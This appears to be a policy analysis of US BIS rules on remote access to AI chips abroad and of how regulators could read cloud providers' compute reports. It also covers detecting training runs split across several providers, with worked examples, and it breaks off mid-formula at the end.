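BIS measures a chip's capacity by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. Using 8-bit operations gives the same result, because the speed doubles while the bit length halves. "Aggregate" TPP is the sum over all the chips.

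The threshold of 12 million TPP corresponds to about 758 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a similar figure from TechCrunch, about 750 H100s or H200s. A B300's 16-bit speed alone gives it a TPP of 36,000, so 334 B300s would exceed the threshold.

Whichever chip the customer uses, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations a second at full speed. At 40% utilisation, a customer exactly on the line could perform 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. The table shows how long it would need to reach different amounts of training compute:

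| Training compute | Time needed at 12 million TPP |
| --- | --- |
| 10^23 FLOP | 4 days |
| 10^24 FLOP | 39 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 months |
| 10^26 FLOP | Nearly 11 years |

This threshold is low by the standards of earlier US rules. The clusters that Biden's executive order covered were at least 133 times as large. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025 but nobody enforced, would have let exporters send one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, as Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains. That is about 1,700 H100s. The comparison is rough because the older allowance was for chips that a recipient bought, while the new threshold is for computing power that customers can use.

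TPP measures how fast the chips could work, and the law firms' accounts mention no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rented 1,000 H100s for a weekend would exceed the limit, though it could do only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP of training in that time. If it rented 700 H100s for two years, it would stay below the limit but could perform 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, more than the European threshold for systemic risk. Few developers would want to spend two years training a model, but the example shows that a capacity limit and a training-compute threshold don't cover the same customers.

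The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Katten describes linked sites as those that share resources, balance workloads or copy data "as a unified whole". A customer with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has 12.7 million TPP, which exceeds the threshold. The same customer would apparently stay below it with 400 at each of two unconnected companies, at least if the companies share nothing.

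It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the chips of different restricted customers. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" within the rule's scope receive at a data centre, while Katten and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) refer to access for "a" company. Ten unrelated Chinese start-ups with 100 H100s each would together have 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise.

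### What a supplier must know, and what happens if nobody answers

An exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips are going to a data centre with a restricted customer above the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that this is the case, so the rule can apply even if nobody told the exporter outright.

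BIS expects the supplier to ask the data centre what KYC checks it does and whether people or companies in the listed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of its customers, and to keep the answers. These questions go further than the licence requirement, which depends on where a company is headquartered. The Singapore company with a 30% Chinese investor wouldn't need a licence on that ground, but the data centre should still mention the investor.

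If the data centre refuses to answer, or can't, the supplier must resolve the matter before shipping, or it is presumed to know about a prohibited use. If a tenant won't name its owners, the data centre can't answer its supplier and may then have trouble buying chips for anyone. The data centre therefore has a strong commercial reason to insist on an answer or find another tenant.

This should work best on data centres that are still growing. A supplier has less leverage over a data centre that already has all the chips it needs, although the licence requirement still applies to that data centre directly. When no licence is needed, the supplier must tell the data centre that it will need one if it later changes to a restricted use.

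Operators that served restricted customers above the 12 million threshold before publication have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from 19 November 2026) to obtain a licence to continue. BIS decides applications case by case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves important questions open about which existing arrangements qualify for this period. WilmerHale adds that the rule doesn't define the "significant" computing power that triggers the deadline, although BIS seems to mean the 12 million threshold.

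### The monthly reports

The rule also requires monthly reports, but these are about hardware. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that somebody will divert them. Shipments to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports them. (Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, which the other firms' summaries of the country restrictions don't include.)

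Each report is due on the first business day of the following month. According to National Law Review, it lists the companies involved and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

A regulator could use these reports to calculate how much computing capacity American companies had added in Malaysia, for example. Multiplying that capacity by time gives an upper limit on the training that could have taken place there. The reports don't include tenants or chip-hours, so they can't show whether any training took place. Malaysia may collect its own information. The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026 that the country's trade minister wanted data centres to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use.

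### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS had previously advised companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. WilmerHale sees the new rule as a significant exception to that advice and questions whether existing law lets BIS impose the whole rule.

BIS's past support for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology, adds to the doubt because it suggests that BIS thought it needed a change in the law. The House of Representatives passed the bill by a large majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law by 18 November. If Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends at the start of January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

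BIS can argue that the rule still regulates hardware. The agency clearly has the authority to restrict what foreign buyers do with some American chips, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. A court could accept this argument when the exporter knows about the tenant before shipping. It seems harder to defend when the chips have been in Malaysia for two years and only the tenant changes, because the chips stay in the same company's possession.

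BIS also says that some of these rentals were already illegal under its October 2023 rule. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* reads this as a retroactive ban that will surprise many companies in China and Southeast Asia. WilmerHale describes it more narrowly, giving the example of exports to a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the compute. BIS wants companies that broke the earlier rule to report themselves, so operators may also have to review old customer files.

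### Cutting customers off or keeping them in view

Egan and Heim argued against a blanket ban on cloud access for Chinese companies. They pointed out that the US government can't take back a chip or control its use once it has left the country, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer is using and cut off access at any time. A ban could also push Chinese developers towards Chinese chips or non-US providers and leave American officials knowing less about them. Egan and Heim wanted restrictions only for companies on the Entity List, with know-your-customer (KYC) checks to help determine whether wider restrictions were necessary.

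The November rule isn't a complete ban, since customers can stay below the threshold or their provider can apply for a licence. But it goes well beyond the Entity List, and a refused customer may go to a data centre without American chips. US rules give BIS no authority over the operator of such a data centre.

The strength of this objection depends on what providers do with their information about customers, which helps a government only if they report it. When Egan and Heim wrote, US cloud companies had no duty to verify who was renting advanced AI chips. If access stays open and providers have no duty to check customers or report large runs, only the provider knows about the customers, and it earns money from them. The case for open access is much stronger when providers have both duties, as in Egan and Heim's proposal.

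The new rule supplies only part of this. Data centres abroad now have good reason to check who owns their customers, and BIS will learn about some restricted customers from licence applications. Data centres will keep what they learn about other customers in their own files unless an investigator asks for it. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the rule as a control on operators of advanced chips at data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia would apparently not trigger it. The January 2024 proposal was aimed at that kind of customer. The November rule also abolished the approval programme under which BIS could ask foreign data centres for their customer lists.

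### Duties on the provider and duties on the developer

The European Union approaches the problem from the other end. Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission about a model above 10^25 FLOP, and the company that rented out the chips has no matching duty. The two systems would therefore treat the same runs very differently. In these invented cases, only the first developer has ties to a listed country:

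| Training run | US rule of November 2026 | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Chinese-owned company uses 1,000 H100s in Malaysia for 30 days (10^24 FLOP) | Licence needed | No notification, because the run is too small |
| A French company trains a model for the European market on rented chips in Paris (2 × 10^25 FLOP) | No licence | The developer notifies the Commission |
| An Indian company trains a model for use only in India on rented chips in Mumbai (10^26 FLOP) | No licence | No notification |

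The developer is better placed than the provider to report a training run because it already knows the details that the provider has to infer, but it is also the one with a reason not to report it. If the French company didn't notify the Commission, its provider would have the contract and a record of the chip-hours, but the Act would not require the provider to send them to the Commission on its own initiative.

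If the provider also had to report, the Commission could check the notification against the provider's report. Even a short report giving the customer's verified identity, the chip type and the number of chip-hours would help. However, the requirement would have to cover customers of every nationality, which the American proposal of January 2024 did not. It would also reveal the business of many companies that had no legal duty to declare anything.

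The run in Mumbai is a hundred times larger than the one in Malaysia, but neither system requires anyone to report it. The data centre's chip supplier would probably ask who owned the Indian company. Once it established that no listed country was involved, it would have no reason under the US rule to ask what the company was training.

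## Reading a provider's aggregate report

A regulator that can't see individual customers' records may still be able to get a provider's totals. As of June 2026, US cloud providers had no binding obligation to share customer information with the government, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Requiring them to report totals would be a smaller step than requiring them to share customer information, because totals don't have to name anyone.

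A provider's total sales don't show whether any customer did a large training run. Suppose a provider sold 30 million H100-hours to 2,000 customers in a 91-day quarter, equivalent to about 13,700 H100s running continuously. At 40% utilisation, they would perform about 4.3 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for four training runs above the European threshold of 10^25. But if every customer used the same amount, each had 15,000 hours, or about seven H100s for the quarter, and could perform only about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

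The total alone does rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP for practical purposes. In 16-bit arithmetic, such a run would need every chip to work at 94% utilisation all quarter. In 8-bit arithmetic, it would need every chip at 47%, which is achievable but would leave no chips for the other 1,999 customers.

The monitor needs more fields to draw any conclusion about runs of 10^25 operations. All the figures in this table are invented, and the last column assumes 16-bit arithmetic at full speed.

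| Field | Reported figure | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Maximum FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total sold | 30 million hours | 4.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Largest customer | 5 million hours | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Tenth-largest customer | 0.7 million hours | 1.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Largest set of chips used together | 1,024 H100s | 3.2 × 10^24 in the quarter | 8.0 × 10^24 in the quarter |
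| Largest customer's training | 2 million hours | 2.8 × 10^24 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Provider's own use | 12 million hours, on top of the 30 million | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |

### The largest customers

The largest customer used 5 million hours, which at 40% utilisation is below the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and everyone else used less. This suggests that nobody trained a model above the threshold, but only if utilisation was under about 56%, the whole run fell within the quarter, and the customer didn't also use another provider.

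In 16-bit arithmetic, utilisation above 56% would be unusual. In 8-bit, the customer could reach 10^25 FLOP at 28% of the chips' peak speed, which is ordinary. The monitor would therefore want to ask this customer which number format it used. The provider's totals cannot confirm the other two conditions.

If the report gives only the largest customer's total, the monitor has to allow for up to six customers with 5 million hours each. The ten largest totals narrow this down. Suppose they are 5.0, 3.6, 2.9, 2.3, 1.9, 1.5, 1.3, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7 million hours. Even at full 8-bit speed, 10^25 FLOP takes 1.4 million H100-hours, so only the top six customers used enough hours. The other 1,994 can't have done such a run on these chips in this quarter. If the monitor knows that everyone trained in 16-bit, only the top three remain.

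A similar inference works on real accounts. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, uses a filing by the GPU cloud company CoreWeave. In the first quarter of 2026, two customers brought in 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue of about $2 billion, and no other customer exceeded 10%. Epoch AI was almost certain that Meta wasn't one of the two, so it concluded that Meta was then paying at most 10% of that revenue, or about $800 million a year. That is roughly a third of the full rate under Meta's $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave.

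### Chips used together

The largest customer could have used its 5 million hours on one big job or on hundreds of small ones. The size of the largest set of chips used together helps distinguish these cases. If no job used more than 1,024 H100s, no job could have taken more than 2.2 million hours, and the customer must have had at least three sets running at once at some point. In 16-bit, a set of that size can't reach 10^25 FLOP in a quarter. In 8-bit, it would need 63% utilisation without interruption, which is very unlikely.

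This field is probably the most useful for ruling out a large run, but the provider has to define "together". A sensible definition is one job on one fast network, rather than a customer's whole reservation, which may include chips in several cities. However, a developer could join two sets of chips over a slower connection if its training method needs little traffic between chips.

### Training and inference

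Suppose the provider classifies 35% of its hours as training. That is 10.5 million hours, or 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at the usual 40% utilization, which would be enough for one large run if a single customer had used all of it. The monitor already knows that no customer did, so a company-wide split between training and inference adds little. A split for each of the largest customers is more helpful. If the top customer used 2 million hours for training and 3 million for inference, its training stayed below the threshold in 16-bit even at full speed.

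This field deserves more weight if the provider measured the workloads than if it copied customers' descriptions. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer with its own data centre that claims to use 20% of its compute for training and 80% for inference, while using the whole facility for one large training run. If the run needs a fast network, a record of which machines were connected could expose the false claim. A provider's report should therefore state whether the split comes from customers or from measurements.

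An honestly reported split between training and inference can also mislead. Some of the 3 million "inference" hours may have gone into reinforcement learning. The training total can also overstate the size of the largest run, because developers use many of their training hours for experiments. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments and other research, not to the final training runs. If the invented customer divides its compute similarly, its largest single run used well under 2 million hours.

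### The provider's own use

The invented provider also trains its own models, and used 12 million hours that it didn't sell. At 40% utilisation, this comes to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider is therefore a better candidate for a large run than any of its customers, and a report that covered only sales would have left out those hours.

Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025. A report on cloud sales would omit the other half, which includes much of the work of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory. Not all of the cloud half goes to outside customers either, because Google includes business use of its own Gemini models there.

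Companies can also change roles quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how xAI, a developer that built its own data centres, agreed to rent out all of Colossus 1 to its competitor Anthropic. The site has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A regulator that collected reports only from established cloud companies would have missed the site.

### Errors that come back every quarter

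A run can span two reporting periods. If a developer uses 10 million H100-hours from mid-February to mid-May, each quarter's report will include about 5 million of them. Each half comes to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the whole run is 1.4 × 10^25. Runs on smaller clusters are more likely to be split this way because they take longer to do the same amount of computation. At 40% utilisation, the set of 1,024 H100s would need about 286 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, so its run would span at least four quarterly reports.

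A rolling total for the past twelve months would reveal most of these runs. The provider would also have to give each large customer a permanent code number. Without one, the monitor can't tell whether the customer that used 5 million hours in March is the same one that used 5 million in June.

If the largest customer is a reseller that passes its chips on to 300 companies, those 5 million hours may appear in both the provider's report and the reseller's, and a regulator that added the two together would count them twice. The regulator might also spend time investigating a large customer that trained nothing. Epoch AI thinks CoreWeave's biggest customer was almost certainly Microsoft, itself one of the largest cloud companies. A simple label for customers that resell computing power would prevent much of this confusion.

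Compute used to run hosted models is harder to assign to a user. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips and sells access to them. Epoch AI's high estimate is that this takes about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Microsoft could reasonably report this compute as its own use, OpenAI's use, or the use of the thousands of businesses that sent the requests. The regulator has to choose one rule and make every provider follow it.

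Idle reserved chips make the estimated compute too high, so they can't undermine a conclusion that a customer stayed below a threshold. If the estimate is above the threshold, the customer may still have stayed below it because some chips sat idle. A provider that records how busy the chips were could report active and idle hours separately.

A mix of chip types can make a compute estimate too high or too low. If the 5 million hours were on the newer B300 instead of the H100, the compute at 40% utilisation would be 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The mix can change within months. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, while their combined computing power doubled because the newer ones were faster. A provider that converts its totals into H100-hours instead of listing each chip model should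 publish the conversion. The conversion is only approximate because, as Epoch AI warns, chips have different strengths and weaknesses.

### Capable models below the threshold

Even with a perfect report, the monitor can learn only whether somebody used enough compute to cross a threshold. *Strategies and Detection Gaps in a Game-Theoretic Model of Compute Governance* (Moon and colleagues, June 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, finds that monitoring by FLOP thresholds alone may miss capable models.

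Game theory deals with choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses. A small invented game, separate from RAND's model, shows how such a gap can arise. A developer decides whether to declare a training run, and a monitor decides whether to inspect. Keeping quiet saves the developer $10 million. An inspection has a 50% chance of finding an undeclared run, and the fine is $200 million. These are the developer's average payoffs:

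| Developer's choice | Monitor inspects | Monitor doesn't inspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declares the run | $0 | $0 |
| Keeps quiet | Loses $90 million | Gains $10 million |

If the monitor inspects more than one developer in ten, a developer that doesn't declare a run loses money on average. If an inspection costs $500,000 and finding an undeclared run is worth $50 million to the public, inspecting is worthwhile when more than 2% of developers are hiding runs. With a high fine, the monitor can deter most concealment with relatively few inspections.

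If the developer can build an equally capable model with compute below the threshold, and the monitor inspects only customers above it, the developer has no chance of being inspected, so even a very large fine would not deter it. The monitor would have to inspect some smaller customers or look for evidence other than compute.

This conclusion depends on the game's assumptions, above all that a smaller run can produce an equally capable model. The game can't show how often this is true, or how many developers would take advantage of it. RAND's finding has the same limitation because it comes from a model of how the parties would behave, not from a count of training runs that real monitors missed.

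Separate evidence suggests that the assumption is sometimes realistic. According to Ansari, fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Fine-tuning a model originally trained with 10^25 FLOP would then take less than 10^23 FLOP, or about 70,000 H100-hours. In the invented report, a customer doing this could be any of the 1,990 outside the top ten.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), also published by RAND, models how falling costs steadily increase the number of actors with a reason to acquire a capability once someone has demonstrated it. At 40% utilisation, none of the invented provider's customers used enough compute for a capability that requires 10^25 FLOP. If the requirement fell to 10^24 FLOP, nine customers would have used enough, and the tenth would be just short.

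Hooker, whom Ansari cites, calls fixed compute thresholds shortsighted, while *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends them as a first filter. As a compromise that takes fairly little effort, the provider's aggregate report should give the actual number of hours, not just whether anyone crossed the threshold. The regulator can then recheck old reports if it later decides that 10^24 FLOP is enough to worry about.

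### Comparing the totals with other evidence

So far the monitor has taken the provider's figures as true. It can check some of them against developers' declarations, electricity use and chip sales.

Suppose the largest customer told the regulator that it had trained a model with 3 × 10^24 FLOP during the quarter, and named the provider. That would be consistent with the provider's report, because the customer's 2 million training hours would produce that amount at 42% utilisation in 16-bit. A declaration of 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would not be consistent, because 2 million hours at full 8-bit speed would produce slightly less. In that case, the customer may have done part of the run in another quarter or at another provider, or the provider may have classified some training as inference. None of these explanations suggests that the customer hid anything, since it declared more compute than the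 recorded hours could produce.

Electricity use provides a check on the hours reported for the whole facility. Customers and the provider together used 42 million hours, equivalent to 19,200 H100s running all quarter. Epoch AI allows 1,453 watts for each H100 and its share of the other computing equipment, for a total of 28 megawatts. Cooling and electrical losses add between 10% and 70% in Epoch AI's calculations, so the meter should show about 31 to 48 megawatts.

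The monitor would therefore expect a reading of 40 megawatts. But if the building is very efficient and loses only 10%, the same reading leaves enough power for another 5,800 H100s. Those chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter at 40% utilisation. The monitor needs to know the building's actual losses before it can rule out an unreported run. It should also treat 1,453 watts as a maximum, because a chip that isn't working at full power uses less.

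Chip sales are more useful for checking reports from the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, or about 12 million if they take two. A regulator that compared sales with providers' reports would find the equivalent of 4 to 8 million H100s missing, mostly because companies were still installing them.

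Comparing reports with chip sales could still reveal a large omission, because a few companies own most AI compute. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Reports from these five companies would therefore cover most of it if they included the companies' own use. Meta, for instance, owned about a tenth of the total and used it for its own products and research.

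The sales estimates vary in quality. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* expresses most confidence in the Nvidia figures, which draw on the company's revenue and shipment disclosures, and least in those for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI (2026) relies mainly on estimates from 2024 to divide AMD's 2025 sales among buyers. If a provider's report disagreed with one of the weaker estimates, the error could easily be in the estimate.

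### A test with OpenAI's public figures

No large provider publishes a report like the invented one, but enough figures are public to try a reconciliation for one large customer, OpenAI, which rents its compute from several cloud companies. OpenAI has disclosed the total power capacity it uses, and the press has reported its spending, so Epoch AI could estimate OpenAI's compute in two ways.

The power method starts from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 1.9 gigawatts a year later. Epoch AI assumes OpenAI's chips resemble what Nvidia was selling at the time, then calculates how many chips of each type the power could run. Its typical Nvidia mix for late 2025 provides the equivalent of about 945 H100s per megawatt, so 1,900 megawatts gives roughly 1.8 million H100 equivalents. The full model, which allows for several uncertainties, gives a median of 1.74 million.

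The spending method uses OpenAI's cloud bills of $6.8 billion for 2024 and $16.3 billion for 2025. If spending grew at a steady rate, OpenAI was paying about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. Converting that to an hourly rate and dividing it by the hourly rental price of one chip gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's version of this calculation has a median of 1.64 million H100 equivalents, which would imply a rental price of about $1.70 an hour for each.

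| Method | H100-equivalents, end of 2024 (90% range) | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) |
| Cloud spending | 506,000 (297,000–773,000) | 1.64 million (1.14–2.41 million) |

The power and spending estimates for 2025 differ by only 6%, which supports Epoch AI's reading of the 1.9 gigawatts as the power of the computing equipment alone. If the figure had included cooling and other losses, the power method would have given just over 1 million H100-equivalents, well below the spending estimate.

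But 6% of OpenAI's compute is still 100,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% utilisation, these could perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a quarter, enough for three runs above the highest threshold now in law. The invented provider's entire sales would be less than 1% of OpenAI's total. A reconciliation on this scale can reveal that a figure is wrong by a factor of two, but not that a training run is missing or what OpenAI did with the chips.

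For 2024, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the power estimate, a difference of 122,000 H100-equivalents. The ranges overlap a great deal, so this difference is weak evidence of undisclosed computing capacity. Spending was also growing so fast that the spending estimate depends heavily on how much of the money was spent late in the year.

The figures for Anthropic disagree more. In 2025 it reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet OpenAI told investors in a memo that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much power capacity as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the two figures may follow different accounting rules. OpenAI might also be mistaken or biased about a competitor's capacity.

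A gap between a provider's reported use and its chip or electricity figures shows only that one of the figures is wrong or that they don't measure the same thing. Before treating it as evidence of undeclared compute, a regulator should check that the gap is larger than the combined uncertainty, lasts for several quarters, and remains after correcting for installation delays and resellers. If reported use is more than the available chips could have supplied, double counting is a likely cause. If reported use is too low to account for the chips or electricity, the regulator has a better reason to ask for the job logs, though the chips may have been idle.

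Outside estimates are most precise for companies with a few well-known data centres. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes its estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory as especially uncertain. For DeepMind, the 90% range at the end of 2025 is 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among its own projects. For SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), the range is only 551,000 to 700,000, because most of its chips were in two data centres that Epoch AI had studied. A regulator would therefore learn more from Google's figures on its internal chip use than from another estimate of how many chips Google has bought.

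## Finding one training run spread over several providers

A developer can divide one training run among several cloud providers, and each may see only a medium-sized job because its records don't cover what customers do elsewhere. Dividing or altering a workload so that no part of it triggers a rule is called compute structuring. Seferis and Fist compare it to structuring in finance, where people break up large transactions to avoid reporting requirements.

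US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so someone with $36,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by making four deposits of $9,000. A bank must therefore add up transactions across its branches. If it knows that several are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day, it must treat them as a single transaction. Splitting deposits to avoid a report is itself a crime, even if the money was obtained legally. But a bank adds up only the transactions it handles, so four deposits at four different banks wouldn't trigger the automatic report at any of them. A bank that suspects someone is splitting deposits to avoid a report must still report its suspicion.

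Compute providers in the United States and the European Union have no general duty to add up the compute used in a customer's jobs. The European and state thresholds for developers apply to all the compute that went into a model, wherever the chips are, so splitting a run among several providers doesn't exempt a developer from its own duty. It does make an undeclared run harder to find. Most developers who use several providers do so for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips.

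A developer can split a run across providers sequentially or in parallel. In a sequential split, the developer trains the model at one provider for a while, then moves the partly trained weights to another and continues there. In a parallel split, machines at several providers train the model at the same time and exchange updates. Seferis and Fist consider the sequential split the easiest and cheapest, because the training itself hardly changes.

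### What four providers would see

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10 million H100-hours, 2.5 million at each of four providers. At 40% utilisation, each share is about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the European threshold, and the whole run is 1.4 × 10^25. In a sequential split, the developer might use 4,096 H100s for about 25 days at each provider in turn. In a parallel split, it might use 1,024 H100s at each provider simultaneously for about 102 days. Suppose also that each provider sold 30 million H100-hours in the same period.

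| Who is looking | What they know | What they can conclude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One provider | A customer used 2.5 million hours, about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP | This customer probably didn't pass 10^25 FLOP here |
| A central body with the four totals | The providers sold 120 million hours, about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP | Enough for 17 runs of 10^25 FLOP, or for none |
| A central body with a shared customer identifier | One customer used 10 million hours, about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP | This customer could have passed the threshold |

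Each provider could be quite confident that no 16-bit run above 10^25 FLOP took place on its machines, because 2.5 million H100-hours provide only 8.9 × 10^24 FLOP even at full 16-bit speed. All four could truthfully report this, and a regulator that relied on their reports would wrongly conclude that no such run had taken place.

Lists of the largest customers don't help much if they leave out the names. Suppose each of four providers lists its top ten customers, who used 2.1 million hours on average. There are 10,000 ways to choose one customer from each list, and the average combination totals 8.4 million hours. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million hours at 40% utilisation, so the regulator would have thousands of possible large runs to consider, nearly all of which never took place.

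A shared identifier is a code that stands for the same customer at every provider. It lets the regulator add up each customer's hours across providers and find the customer with 10 million. The regulator still doesn't know whether that customer trained one model or four. Four models of 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP would each be below the threshold, and the developer would have no reason to declare them as systemic risks.

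The timing of the jobs would help show whether they belong to one training run. In a sequential split, each job starts soon after the previous one ends, and a file large enough to hold the model is transferred between providers before the next job starts. In a parallel split, the jobs run at the same time and exchange data throughout. The regulator could also ask the developer for each model's size and number of training tokens, then check whether training four such models would account for the chip-hours.

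### Adding up one customer's jobs

The method that Seferis and Fist propose, Algorithm 2 in their paper, looks for combinations of one customer's jobs that could amount to a large run. It builds on their rule for classifying single jobs by total operations, speed and bandwidth, and goes through these steps:

1. List all the jobs that the customer is running or has booked, and note the earliest start and the latest end.
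2. For every time interval within that period, collect the jobs that could be training according to the classification rule.
3. Find jobs that follow one another. Add up their operations, and divide the sum by their combined duration to get a rate. If the sum or the rate reaches its limit, mark the customer for inspection.
4. Find jobs that run at the same time and exchange more than a set amount of data. Add up their operations and compare the sum and the rate with the same limits.
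5. Combine the sequential jobs with the parallel ones that exchange data, and check once more.

The law sets the limit on total operations. At the chips' full 16-bit speed, any two of the four jobs in the example add up to 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the European threshold. Because the list includes booked jobs, a central body could flag the customer as soon as the customer reserved chips at the second provider, before most of a sequential run was done.

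The sequential step doesn't check whether the jobs are related. A company that trains an unrelated small model every month, using 2 × 10^24 possible operations each time, would reach 10^25 after five months. An inspector would then have to establish that there were five separate models. This is tolerable if an inspection means a few questions and a look at the checkpoint files, but not if it means a formal investigation.

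The rate limit is meant to make a hidden frontier run take at least three years, but it could produce even more false alarms. The limit is about 1,070 H100s for a threshold of 10^26 operations, and only 107 for the European threshold. As printed, the algorithm flags a customer who reaches either the total or the rate, so under the European threshold it would flag a company that rented 110 H100s for a single day. Flagging only customers who reach both would fit the aim better, since a run that stays below the rate limit would take years.

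One proposed limit on exchanged data is the size of a frontier model multiplied by the expected number of updates, then reduced by a few orders of magnitude. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 gigabytes. With 100,000 updates, the product is 14 million gigabytes, and a thousandth of that is 14,000 gigabytes. Over 102 days, this averages about 13 megabits a second, which a business could exceed by copying datasets or backups between clouds. Somebody also has to match the data leaving one provider with the data arriving at another, which requires much more detailed records than chip-hours.

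Seferis and Fist support their method with reasoning alone. They didn't test it on real or simulated job records, so its detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Their title calls detection "likely feasible", a judgment that depends on five assumptions about providers and developers.

### The five assumptions in 2026

The assumption that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training is reasonable for the largest runs. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Finishing a run that size in three months would take about 160,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and few companies have that many to rent out.

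But a provider too small to host a whole run can still host part of one. In the four-provider example, each company needs only about 1,100 H100s for its quarter of the run. At the end of 2025, owners outside the top five had nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, in theory enough for about 5,000 clusters of that size. The real number is much lower, because many chips are in smaller groups, are not yet running or are not for rent, but it is still likely to be well above ten. Epoch AI also estimates that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of all AI compute at the end of 2025. A reporting scheme that covered only the largest cloud companies could therefore miss all four parts of the run in the example.

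Providers keep the basic records the method needs, since they must bill for chips and hours. Whether they keep the network records is less certain, and Seferis and Fist don't specify how long they should. To detect a run that lasts 102 days, a monitor needs at least 102 days of traffic records. Rahman and Tajdari add that the whole defence depends on each provider classifying its customers' jobs correctly, and would fail if customers could reliably disguise training. The three-limit rule is less exposed to this problem than Rahman and Tajdari's classifier because it depends mostly on size.

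The assumption about identity is hard to meet. According to Seferis and Fist, providers already collect names, billing addresses, card details and internet addresses. These identify the account holder but not necessarily the company behind it. Algorithm 2 groups jobs by customer identity, so if four subsidiaries of one company each rent from a different provider, it treats them as four harmless customers. A KYC check that records the ultimate owner would help, as long as every provider records the owner in the same way. Banks already use a standard 20-character code for companies, the Legal Entity Identifier, and compute providers could adopt it for both the customer and its parent.

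Reporting to a central body is the assumption furthest from reality. Seferis and Fist describe it as only partly implemented, and it was still voluntary in the United States in mid-2026. They suggest that providers might exchange key information voluntarily. But customer lists are valuable to competitors, and companies would probably want legal protection before exchanging them.

Finally, they assume that a developer would accept a training run of at most around 18 months, compared with a typical 100 days. They consider the method successful if it forces a hidden run to take three years or more.

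How long a developer can wait depends on how quickly the field moves. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates the longest worthwhile run with a formula from Epoch AI:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

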